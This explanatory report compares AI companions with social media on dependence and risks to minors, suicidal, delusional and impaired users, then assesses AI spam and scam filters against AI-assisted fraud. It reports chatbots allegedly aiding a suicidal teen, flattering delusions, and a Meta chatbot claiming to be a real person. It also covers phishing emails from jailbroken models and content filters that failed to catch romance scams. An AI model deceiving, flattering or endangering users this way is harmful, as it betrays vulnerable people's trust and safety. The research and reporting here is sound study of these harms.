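People can also grieve for an AI companion without having been dependent on it, just as they can grieve for a dog. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on lost or altered companions, includes a Norwegian study that interviewed 25 Replika users over time. Updates and technical faults damaged their trust and made the companion seem like someone else, which led users to give up the relationship. Leaving was an unhappy outcome, but it would be hard for people who had lost control of their use.

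Losing an AI companion can hurt people even if they were never dependent on it. A company can change a companion's personality overnight for legal, technical or commercial reasons, and users have no say. Platforms also annoy people when they redesign a feed, but they don't present the feed as a friend.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Dolan reports on a 2026 review led by Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University. It examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, and concluded that the studies had demonstrated neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

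Both terms have stricter meanings in psychology than in conversation. In attachment theory, someone who is attached to a person or thing:

- wants to stay close to it;
- turns to it when distressed;
- uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world;
- feels distress when separated from it.

Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it displace other priorities or continuing it despite harm. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance does not by itself meet this definition.

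Even the trial by Kirk and colleagues does not meet this standard. It measured distress at separation, and its questions about reliance nearly covered whether people turned to the chatbot with their problems. But it did not establish that anyone used the chatbot as a secure base, and it could not test loss of control.

The review also has weaknesses. The reviewers had lost the records of their original search, so they had to reconstruct their selection of studies, and they do not claim it is complete. Two of the 12 studies were preprints, and the machines studied ranged from animal-like care robots to modern chatbots. A review like this can show that the evidence for addiction is poor without ruling out that some people are addicted.

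Others find the concept of addiction useful. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. It is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, not a trial. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a summary of a talk by a UK AI Security Institute researcher, describes the gap between wanting and liking as "addiction-like", which is a weaker claim than saying the trial's participants were addicted.

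There is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, finds that many researchers have adapted criteria from studies of the internet, social media and gaming. These include salience (the activity dominates someone's thoughts), tolerance (they need more of it) and withdrawal. But the same criteria can mean something different when the product is also a tool. A programmer who uses an AI assistant all day and feels helpless during an outage may seem to show salience and withdrawal, but may simply rely on it for work, as an accountant relies on a spreadsheet.

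The DSM-5 lists neither chatbot addiction nor social media addiction, but both technologies can waste people's time or make them unhappy without meeting a clinical definition. The most useful missing evidence is on whether people can control their chatbot use, including whether they fail when they try to cut down and whether they neglect sleep, work or friends because of chatbots.

### Comparing chatbots with social media

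None of the studies described here measured dependence on both chatbots and social media in the same people with the same test. The evidence on chatbots is strong on different questions from the evidence on social media.

| | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Use beyond what people want | Limits that people set themselves cut use by 16% | Not tested in the two four-week trials |
| Wanting that outlasts liking | Not tested in the trials of payments and limits | Found in some users, more often with friendly chatbots and emotional subjects |
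| Effect on well-being | Leaving Facebook improved it by 0.09 SD | No difference between friendly and cold versions |
| Time spent in the trial | 153 minutes a day, including web browsing | 5 to 10 minutes a day, set by the researchers |

The well-being results don't show that social media does more harm than chatbots, because the studies made different comparisons. The Facebook experiment compared people who used the platform with people who did not. Kirk and colleagues compared friendly chatbots with cold ones, so they would not have detected a harm that both kinds caused equally. These trials also did not estimate how much chatbot use self-control problems cause, so the figure could be higher or lower than the 31% estimated for social media.

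Researchers could make a fair comparison by recruiting people who use both social media and chatbots, and offering them the tool from the social media trial to limit their use of each. They would have to separate chatting from practical tasks such as preparing tax returns, because someone who limits their use of a chatbot for those tasks is not resisting temptation.

Even then, the answer would depend on the measure. Suppose people cut their social media use from 120 minutes a day to 100, and their use of a companion app from 10 minutes to 7. A larger share of the companion app use would be unwanted (30% compared with 17%), but social media would account for almost seven times as many unwanted minutes.

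Until someone runs such a study, the evidence supports a claim about chatbot design better than it supports a ranking of the two technologies. A chatbot that behaves like a friend makes people somewhat more attached than a colder one does, but it doesn't make them healthier. Developers can therefore reduce the risk of attachment without removing the features that make a chatbot useful, since people found the colder versions just as helpful and came to like them more over the weeks.

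## Which users are most at risk, and is AI riskier for them than a feed?

The average effects in the trials so far may not apply to the users who may be most at risk: minors, people in suicidal crisis, people prone to delusions, and adults who are isolated or cognitively impaired. A chatbot they confide in can harm them by agreeing, in private, with a dangerous idea, but it can also recognise that they need help and tell them where to get it.

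### How a small share becomes many people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how many users are in trouble. Platformer converted its percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
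| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together to get a total. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. If the shares have stayed the same, at least 700,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and at least 1.5 million show each of the other signs. The numbers over a year would be higher, because different people are in crisis in different weeks.

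OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change these estimates significantly, partly because its detection system flags some people by mistake. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are in crisis, and a system finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would flag 900 people correctly and about 500 wrongly.

The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many who are suicidal, even if it has no effect on them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of these users would have been in crisis without the chatbot.

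### Minors

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (reported in Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Other estimates vary widely. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), cites one American survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and another in which only 9% used Character.AI, a companion app. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a companion. For example, teenagers in a British survey preferred ChatGPT as their "companion".

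In Gallup's survey, respondents who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the others, but the researchers said they could not tell why. Feeds may well reach more lonely young people than AI companions do. Six in ten respondents often or always scrolled when they felt lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found seeing people in person.

Feeds and chatbots may also harm teenagers in different ways. Braghieri and colleagues suspected that Facebook harmed students by making them compare themselves with others. A chatbot may instead make friendship with people seem like hard work, since it is always available and rarely disagrees. JCOTS describes a small study of high-school students that raised this concern. However, nearly 40% of the teenage companion users in the American survey said they had practised social skills with an AI and then used them with real people.

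JCOTS also describes a study of 318 Reddit posts by self-identified teenage users of Character.AI. Some posts described obsessive use, lost sleep, falling grades and isolation, though forum posts can't show how common these experiences are.

Teenagers who are already anxious or depressed may be the most likely to become dependent on AI. In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more dependent on AI in the second, partly because they used it for escape and company. Earlier dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

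This is evidence that AI dependence is not a major cause of these teenagers' distress. But two surveys could easily miss an effect that is small, slow or limited to a few people. The year-long study of adults in four Western countries found that social chatbot use and loneliness each predicted the other.

### Character.AI and the Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after extensive and sometimes sexually explicit conversations with characters on Character.AI, according to Futurism. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. She alleged that the app had drawn her son into an abusive relationship and had not responded properly when he talked about suicide.

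Character.AI said it was heartbroken and had added safety features. In court, it argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its characters' messages. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

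In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. This is a much stronger measure than a warning, but it works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and JCOTS points out that people can get around many age checks. Teenagers who are shut out can also switch to a general-purpose chatbot.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In announcing the sale, Character.AI said that the service will continue and that the buyer will receive adults' data but not minors' accounts or data. Adults who confided in a character may therefore find their conversations held by a company they have never heard of.

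### People in suicidal crisis

A feed can endanger a suicidal person without talking to them. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of material about depression and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest, some of which she had not asked for. In 2022 a coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

A chatbot can go further than a feed because it can discuss a person's own plans with them. It also has more chances to intervene, because people may tell it things they have told nobody else. The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, concerns both possibilities.

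Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Fortune (2025) describes their allegations. Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, but later told it about his suicidal thoughts. It allegedly gave him information about methods, often without mentioning any source of help, and advised him on hiding the marks of an earlier attempt. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.

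In its answer, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

Most of these facts could be true together. The 1,275 mentions would include any advice to ring a suicide helpline, so they can't all be counted as encouragement. The 100 referrals don't show that ChatGPT was safe if it gave him dangerous help at other times. The 377 flags may matter more, because they suggest that OpenAI's software detected the danger while the conversations continued. According to the complaint, OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, as it does requests for copyrighted material. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its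 safeguards had sometimes failed and that it needed to strengthen them in long conversations.

Raine's case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The proceeding began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). It was still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

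Eight American states also sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states might be able to prove this without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

Lawsuits also cover only alleged harms, and leave out cases where a chatbot persuaded someone to get help. Tests give a better idea of how often chatbots respond well. JCOTS describes one in which researchers simulated teenagers in crisis, including suicidal ones, with 10 general-purpose and 15 companion chatbots.

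| Outcome | General-purpose chatbots | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | More than 80% | 22% |
| Recognised the need for professional care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the user to a specific source of help | 73% | 11% |

The gap suggests that design matters a lot, since both kinds of chatbot are built on language models. But the test covered only a few simulated situations, and real crises often develop over weeks.

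Another study in the report analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm 56% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it almost 10% of the time. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the percentages probably don't apply to ordinary users. But the worst failures occurred in more than one conversation.

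OpenAI has reported improvements since Raine's death. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measure the chatbot's replies rather than what happens to users afterwards.

### People prone to delusions

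The argument that a chatbot is riskier than a feed is strongest for people prone to delusions. Suppose a man suspects his neighbours of spying on him. A feed may show him videos about hidden cameras, but unlike a chatbot, it can't tell him that he is right about his neighbours or help him explain how the van parked outside fits in. A friend would probably object at some point, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may keep agreeing and invent supporting facts.

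A *New York Times* investigation cited by JCOTS documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. In another case, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and himself. A federal judge let that case proceed in April 2026 but did not decide whether the allegation was true, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

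These cases make it plausible that chatbots worsen some delusions, but they can't show how often. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and talk more, including to a chatbot, so heavy use can be an early symptom. Researchers would also need to know how many people develop similar delusions from online videos or forums, or without any technology involved.

A chatbot can also challenge a delusion, which a feed is poorly suited to do. In an example from OpenAI, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges the user's fear, says plainly that no outside force can steal thoughts, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted person.

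OpenAI's tests suggest that replies like this have become more common. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, or 61 for every 100 from GPT-4o. The clinicians also disagreed about 23 to 29% of the time on what counted as a good reply, so there may be no version that all of them would consider safe.

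Memory could help with this problem as well as make it worse, because a month of messages can show that someone is losing touch with reality even when each message seems harmless. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that only becomes clear over time, though so far only for self-harm and harm to others. It has also announced a way for adults to choose someone to notify if they may need support, and it already sends safety notifications to parents who use its parental controls. But a model that learns to recognise vulnerable users could also learn to exploit them, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

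### Isolated and cognitively impaired adults

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI for company or emotional support. Of these, 39% agreed that AI "understands me better than most people", which is about one in ten adult internet users.

For someone with few friends, a chatbot may be better than nothing, but it could also make other people seem less appealing. JCOTS describes an experiment in which researchers assigned about 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those who talked to a sycophantic one found that later conversations with people took more effort, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. A feed can also take time away from friends, but it doesn't offer an easier kind of conversation.

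On the other hand, people may confide in a chatbot when they would not confide in anyone else. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that 51% of 3,800 young people found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists, although people close to them still ranked highest. A chatbot could therefore direct isolated people towards help.

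Cognitively impaired adults are at risk because they may not realise that a chatbot isn't a person. In August 2025 Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old American whose thinking had declined after a stroke. A flirtatious Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries. Meta declined to comment on his death.

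A feed could have shown Wongbandue a false profile, but it could not have replied when he doubted that the woman was real. Human scammers also answer such doubts, and older people are among their targets, but a chatbot can keep deceiving someone without any person intending it. This is a single case, and there is little research on how people with dementia or similar conditions use chatbots.

### The new laws on companion chatbots

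American states have started to regulate these risks. In 2025 New York required companies that offer AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further. JCOTS lists its main requirements for companion chatbots:

- a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm;
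- no sexually explicit material for users the company knows to be minors;
- for minors, a notice that the chatbot is not human and a reminder to take a break every three hours.

Another 16 states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, several of them modelled on SB 243. The laws contain many exemptions. SB 243 doesn't apply to smart speakers or video games, for example, and several advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry secured such changes. JCOTS warns that the exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots. That would be a serious gap, because in a British government study only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product sold for companionship.

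Some of the requirements also seem weak. A teenager who talks to a companion for an hour every night will never see a three-hour reminder. Notices that a chatbot is not human may not help much either. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people that advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence, and Wongbandue's conversations with "Big sis Billie" carried a label identifying the messages as AI-generated.

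JCOTS calls the available policy solutions "untested" but still recommends legislation. It argues that some users have suffered extreme harm, that voluntary measures largely failed with social media, and that laws requiring companies to disclose information would produce better evidence.

The effect of SB 243 will be hard to measure. OpenAI had changed its models and Character.AI had restricted minors before the law took effect, so any improvement in 2026 could be due to those changes. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean chatbots have become better at detecting people in danger, or that more people in danger are talking to them.

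## Does AI protect people from spam and scams more than it helps scammers?

AI filters protect almost everyone with an email account, usually without their noticing. They hide spam (unwanted bulk messages) and scams (attempts to trick people out of money or information) before anyone reads them. Scammers also use AI to write messages and keep up long conversations with their victims. The two effects are hard to compare because technology companies mostly count blocked messages, while police and banks count the money people lose.

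### How a filter decides

Early learning filters counted words. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft described one in 1998, and the method became popular a few years later. The filter compares how often each word appears in known spam and in honest mail, then multiplies the ratios:

odds of spam = starting odds × (frequency of word 1 in spam ÷ frequency in honest mail) × (the same for word 2) × …

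Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. If the word "prize" appears in 4% of spam and 0.1% of honest mail, a message containing it has odds of 40 to 1. If the message also contains "meeting", which appears in 0.5% of spam and 5% of honest mail, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of spam. The method treats words as independent, which they aren't, but it worked well enough to be useful.

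Filtering by wording alone is weak because spammers can choose their words. "Your parcel is delayed" could come from a courier or a thief. Modern filters therefore also consider the sender's reputation, where the links lead and how senders and recipients behave. The parcel message looks much more suspicious if it comes from a day-old address that has written to 50,000 strangers in an hour and hundreds of them have reported it. CircleID (2019) quotes a Google manager saying that every email has "thousands of potential signals", and that machine learning finds patterns in them that people writing rules might miss. Lists of known threats also go out of date quickly. According to Google, 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next.

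The newest tools run on the phone itself. Google Messages moves known spam to a separate folder and uses an AI model to check texts from unknown senders for suspicious patterns. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a similar feature for calls, which warns the user during the conversation if what the caller says resembles a scam. The call feature is off by default, checks only calls already flagged as potential scams, and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. These limits protect privacy and should reduce false alarms, but the feature can't warn someone who has mistaken a scammer for a friend and saved their number.

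Most of this protection predates generative AI. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* (2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT, found that several filters already caught about 99% or more of spam. Bitdefender's filter missed about 6 spam emails in 10,000 in that test and about 2 in 10,000 in a 2026 Virus Bulletin test. The two tests used different spam, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that AI-written spam has overwhelmed good filters.

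A spam filter also has little in common with a personalised chatbot, since it doesn't hold conversations, act like a friend or depend on its user's approval. A company could keep its spam filter and close its companion app, so the benefits of filtering are a poor defence of the app.

### When most warnings are wrong

A filter can be accurate and still give many false warnings, because honest messages usually far outnumber scams. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are scams, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest messages. It catches 95 scams and flags 99 honest messages, so only 49% of its warnings are right.

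The result depends heavily on how common scams are. The table applies the same filter to a million items in three situations. The last uses a real rate from the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), which found that about one in 10,000 payments is fraudulent.

| What the filter checks | Share that is bad | Bad items caught | Honest items flagged | Warnings that are right |
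|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inbox where half the mail is spam | 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| The messages in the example | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Bank payments | 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A bank that used this filter would interrupt more than 100 payments for every fraud it caught. If it required stronger evidence before interrupting a payment, it would miss more frauds. Mistakes can also do more harm in banking than in email, because a blocked deposit can lose someone a house, while an honest newsletter in the spam folder is a small nuisance.

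People also stop paying attention to warnings they see too often. A paper from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator suggests showing fewer of them on low-risk payments, because habit and fatigue can make warnings less effective.

### Independent tests

The best evidence on filtering comes from Virus Bulletin, a security publication that sends the same emails to many filters at once. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) covers a 16-day test in May 2026 that used 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones. Eight of the 11 filters with published results caught at least about 99.9% of the spam and flagged none of the legitimate emails. The best filter missed about 12 spam emails. The weakest, an open-source filter called Rspamd, caught 68% of the spam and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the legitimate emails, so how well people are protected depends a lot on which filter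 they have.

The published results may make the industry's spam filters look better than they are. Half of the products in the test took part privately, and the published results don't cover Gmail or Outlook. Results can also change quickly. A filter from the company Coro caught 92.8% of spam in the March edition of Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) and 99.9% in the May test.

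A filter that made no mistakes on the 1,177 honest emails could still wrongly flag up to about one in 400. Almost four-fifths of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, which collects it at decoy addresses. Such addresses attract mass mailings, so the test provides little evidence about scams written for one particular person. Răileanu and Luca also found that filters did worse on emails sent through genuine business services and accounts, which have good reputations.

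Detecting scams during a phone call is harder. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested five language models on real and synthetic calls. Three of them, including GPT-4o, caught every scam. But when the models judged synthetic calls in progress, only 70 to 77% of most models' warnings were right, compared with 95 to 100% when they judged whole calls afterwards. A real bank and a scammer posing as one may begin a call in much the same way, so a model that warns early has less evidence to tell them apart.

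The share of false warnings would probably be higher in daily life, where scams are rarer. Suppose half the calls in such a test were scams. A model that caught all of them and was right in 75% of its warnings would also have flagged a third of the honest calls. Someone who gets one scam in every 100 calls would receive 33 false warnings for each correct one. Checking only suspicious calls, as Google does, should reduce false warnings, but Google gives no error rate for its feature.

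A correct warning helps only if the person acts on it. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested 60 people in a simulated phone scam and gave half of them a single warning. The warned group was slightly more suspicious on average, by 0.25 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect, so one warning may still help a little.

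### What companies report

Companies' own figures cover far more people than these tests, but outsiders can't check them. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing (messages that pose as a trusted sender to get passwords, money or other information). It says this includes nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If Gmail misses one spam email in 1,000, about 14 million still get through every day.

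Google gave the same percentage in 2019, when it reported that new machine-learning software was blocking another 100 million messages a day. Gmail had 1.5 billion users at the time, so this spared each user about two messages a month. Neither figure shows how many legitimate emails Gmail hides or how much money its filtering saves people.

Google (2025) also claims that Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total combines the ones Android blocks with the ones it only warns about, and nobody has confirmed how many were malicious. Google's other evidence is weaker:

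- With the polling company YouGov, it surveyed 5,100 smartphone users in the United States, Brazil and India who had encountered a scam attempt. Android users reported fewer scam texts than iPhone users. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how often scammers target them.
- It paid Leviathan Security Group to compare phones. The top Android phone scored 31 out of 33 and the iPhone 23.25, but the scores count security features, not the scams they stop.
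- It uses language models in Chrome's enhanced protection against dangerous websites, but gives no separate results for them.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade body, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted to steal. Unauthorised fraud means payments that the account holder did not approve, such as purchases with a stolen card. The 70p excludes authorised fraud, where a scammer persuades the victim to make the payment. Including losses from authorised fraud would lower the figure to 57p, although this calculation leaves out some authorised fraud that banks also stop.

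The £1.68 billion also doesn't measure AI's contribution, because banks use fixed rules, passcodes and human investigators as well. The value of blocked payments is not the same as the money victims would otherwise have lost, because a criminal whose first purchase fails may succeed with another card.

UK Finance reports a result more directly relevant to social media. In a test with a major platform, sharing the banks' intelligence raised the detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%. UK Finance doesn't give the starting detection rate, so the platform may still have missed most of these advertisements.

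### AI-written emails to older people

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested phishing emails written by AI models on 108 older volunteers in California, who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Each volunteer received one to three of the emails, 268 in total. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

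With so few people, the true rate among similar volunteers could be from about 6% to 18%. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within days, which may have made them more careful than usual. But people who click do not always lose money. One of the 12, a retired doctor of 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

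The study also had no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the phishing more effective. Heiding and colleagues made that comparison in an earlier experiment, published in 2024. They sent 101 people either generic phishing emails or emails tailored to them by human experts, AI or both together. About 12% clicked a link in the generic emails, compared with 54% for the experts' emails and 54% for the AI's. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between AI and the experts.

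Those results suggest that AI's main advantage is that it saves time. An expert who needs half an hour to research and write each message can reach 16 people in a working day. If software does equally well in seconds, a scammer can send tailored messages to people who were previously not worth the effort. Personal data helps here, though it mostly did not in the political experiments, perhaps because a message about someone's own job or club looks genuine. But generic and tailored emails can differ in other ways too, so personal facts may not account for the whole rise from 12% to 54%.

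### AI in romance fraud

In some scams, the fraudster spends weeks befriending or courting a victim before suggesting a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to do the work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. The researchers later added questions about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said they used it every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. Charities and survivor networks referred many of the interviewees, so the sample may not represent the whole industry.

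Nobody described a fully automated scam to the researchers. Some interviewees said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the AI models, and more experienced people took over when it was time to get the victim's money. In one operation, however, 87% of the staff did scripted chatting that a model could take over.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could earn people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers texted two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training and the other was an AI system. The conversations were friendly but not romantic. Volunteers trusted the AI more, and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

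The two partners recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so some of the gap may be due to which app people wanted. The human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their normal duties, not practised criminals. Volunteers also had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas many real targets never answer the first message. The experiment shows that AI can keep up the deception for a week and gain people's trust, but installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings.

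One volunteer said that talking to the AI was "almost addictive", and others praised how well it listened. Commercial chatbots that aren't designed to steal can have the same qualities. This makes such scams hard to detect from the messages alone, because a swindler, a companion app and a friend could all ask about someone's day and remember the answer.

The researchers also tested three content filters that developers use to check chatbots' output. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of simulated tax scams and 76% of simulated shopping scams. None of the three correctly identified any of 250 simulated romance scams, and the few conversations they flagged were flagged by mistake, over innocent remarks. The test was severe, because the conversations stopped before anyone mentioned an investment and two of the filters are designed to detect abuse rather than fraud. But a filter that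 detects a scam only when the scammer requests money may warn the victim only after weeks of growing trust.

### Why loss figures can't isolate AI

Official figures show people are losing more money to fraud. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), which summarises an FBI report. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion of that, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer complaints, counted $15.9 billion in scam losses, up from $12.5 billion. The FBI and FTC totals overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice.

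The most common scams are not the most expensive. The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar impersonation, more than about any other crime, but phishing is not among its ten costliest crimes. The tenth, card and cheque fraud, cost $282 million, so phishing losses must have averaged less than $1,500 per complaint. Investment scams cost $8.6 billion across 72,984 complaints, or about $118,000 each. A phishing email can be the first step in a bigger fraud that the FBI counts under another heading, but most of the money is lost in a small number of large thefts. The Daily Hodl quotes an FTC official as saying that losses have risen since 2020 largely because more people reported losing $100,000 or more.

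The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 figures. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. AI-related losses from investment scams were $632 million, or 7% of all investment scam losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

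The FBI acknowledges that its count may be too low. Victims can't know whether a scammer used ChatGPT to write the messages they received. But the count could also exaggerate AI's effect, because a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the scam worked because of it. A human-written script might have worked too, or the scammer might have sold shares in a fake AI company without using AI at all.

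Scaling up the reported losses doesn't solve this. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both that figure and the group's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's. The estimates are meant to include victims who don't report, but the larger AI figure adds no information about what AI did.

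Changes in reporting could also distort the trend. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, law enforcement agencies believe that only 2 to 6.7% of victims report their losses. If the share rose from 4% to 5%, reported losses would grow by 25% without any increase in fraud. That would account for nearly all of the rise the FBI recorded. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar scam operations with and without AI, or know which tools scammers used in a representative sample of cases.

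### Where defence leads and where it lags

Measured by number of messages, AI protects people far more than it harms them, because good filters stop almost all mass spam. Nobody yet knows whether it saves people more money than it helps scammers steal. The largest losses tend to come from long deceptions that end with the victim approving a payment, and filters are weakest against these.

British figures separate the two kinds of payment. The 2025 figures in the table come from Payment Expert (2026), and those for the first half of 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Changes are measured against the same period a year earlier.

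| Type of fraud | 2025 | Change | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £703.4m | −5% | £343.5m | −2% |
| Authorised by the victim | £576.4m | +19% | £316m | +22% |

Among authorised frauds, investment scams rose by 40% in 2025 and romance scams by 23%, while impersonation scams fell by 12%, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. This pattern is consistent with criminals moving from deceiving security systems to deceiving people. It doesn't show that AI caused the move, because criminals without AI would also have reason to switch if banks had become better at stopping stolen cards.

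Banks may have made some progress even though authorised losses rose. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, saw attempted scams at nine British financial institutions rise by 62% in 2025, much faster than the national losses. If its figures are representative, the average attempt made less money than before. But better detection would also increase the number of attempts that BioCatch sees.

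Long scams are difficult to stop partly because no single company sees the whole scam. The messaging company may see the friendship but not the payment. The bank sees the payment, but the real customer makes it on their usual phone and may insist that it is genuine. UK Finance (2026) reports that romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before realising the truth. Google is adding a model to its messaging app meant to detect the gradual patterns of romance and job scams, but has not published results. The model could not help if the conversation took place in another company's app.

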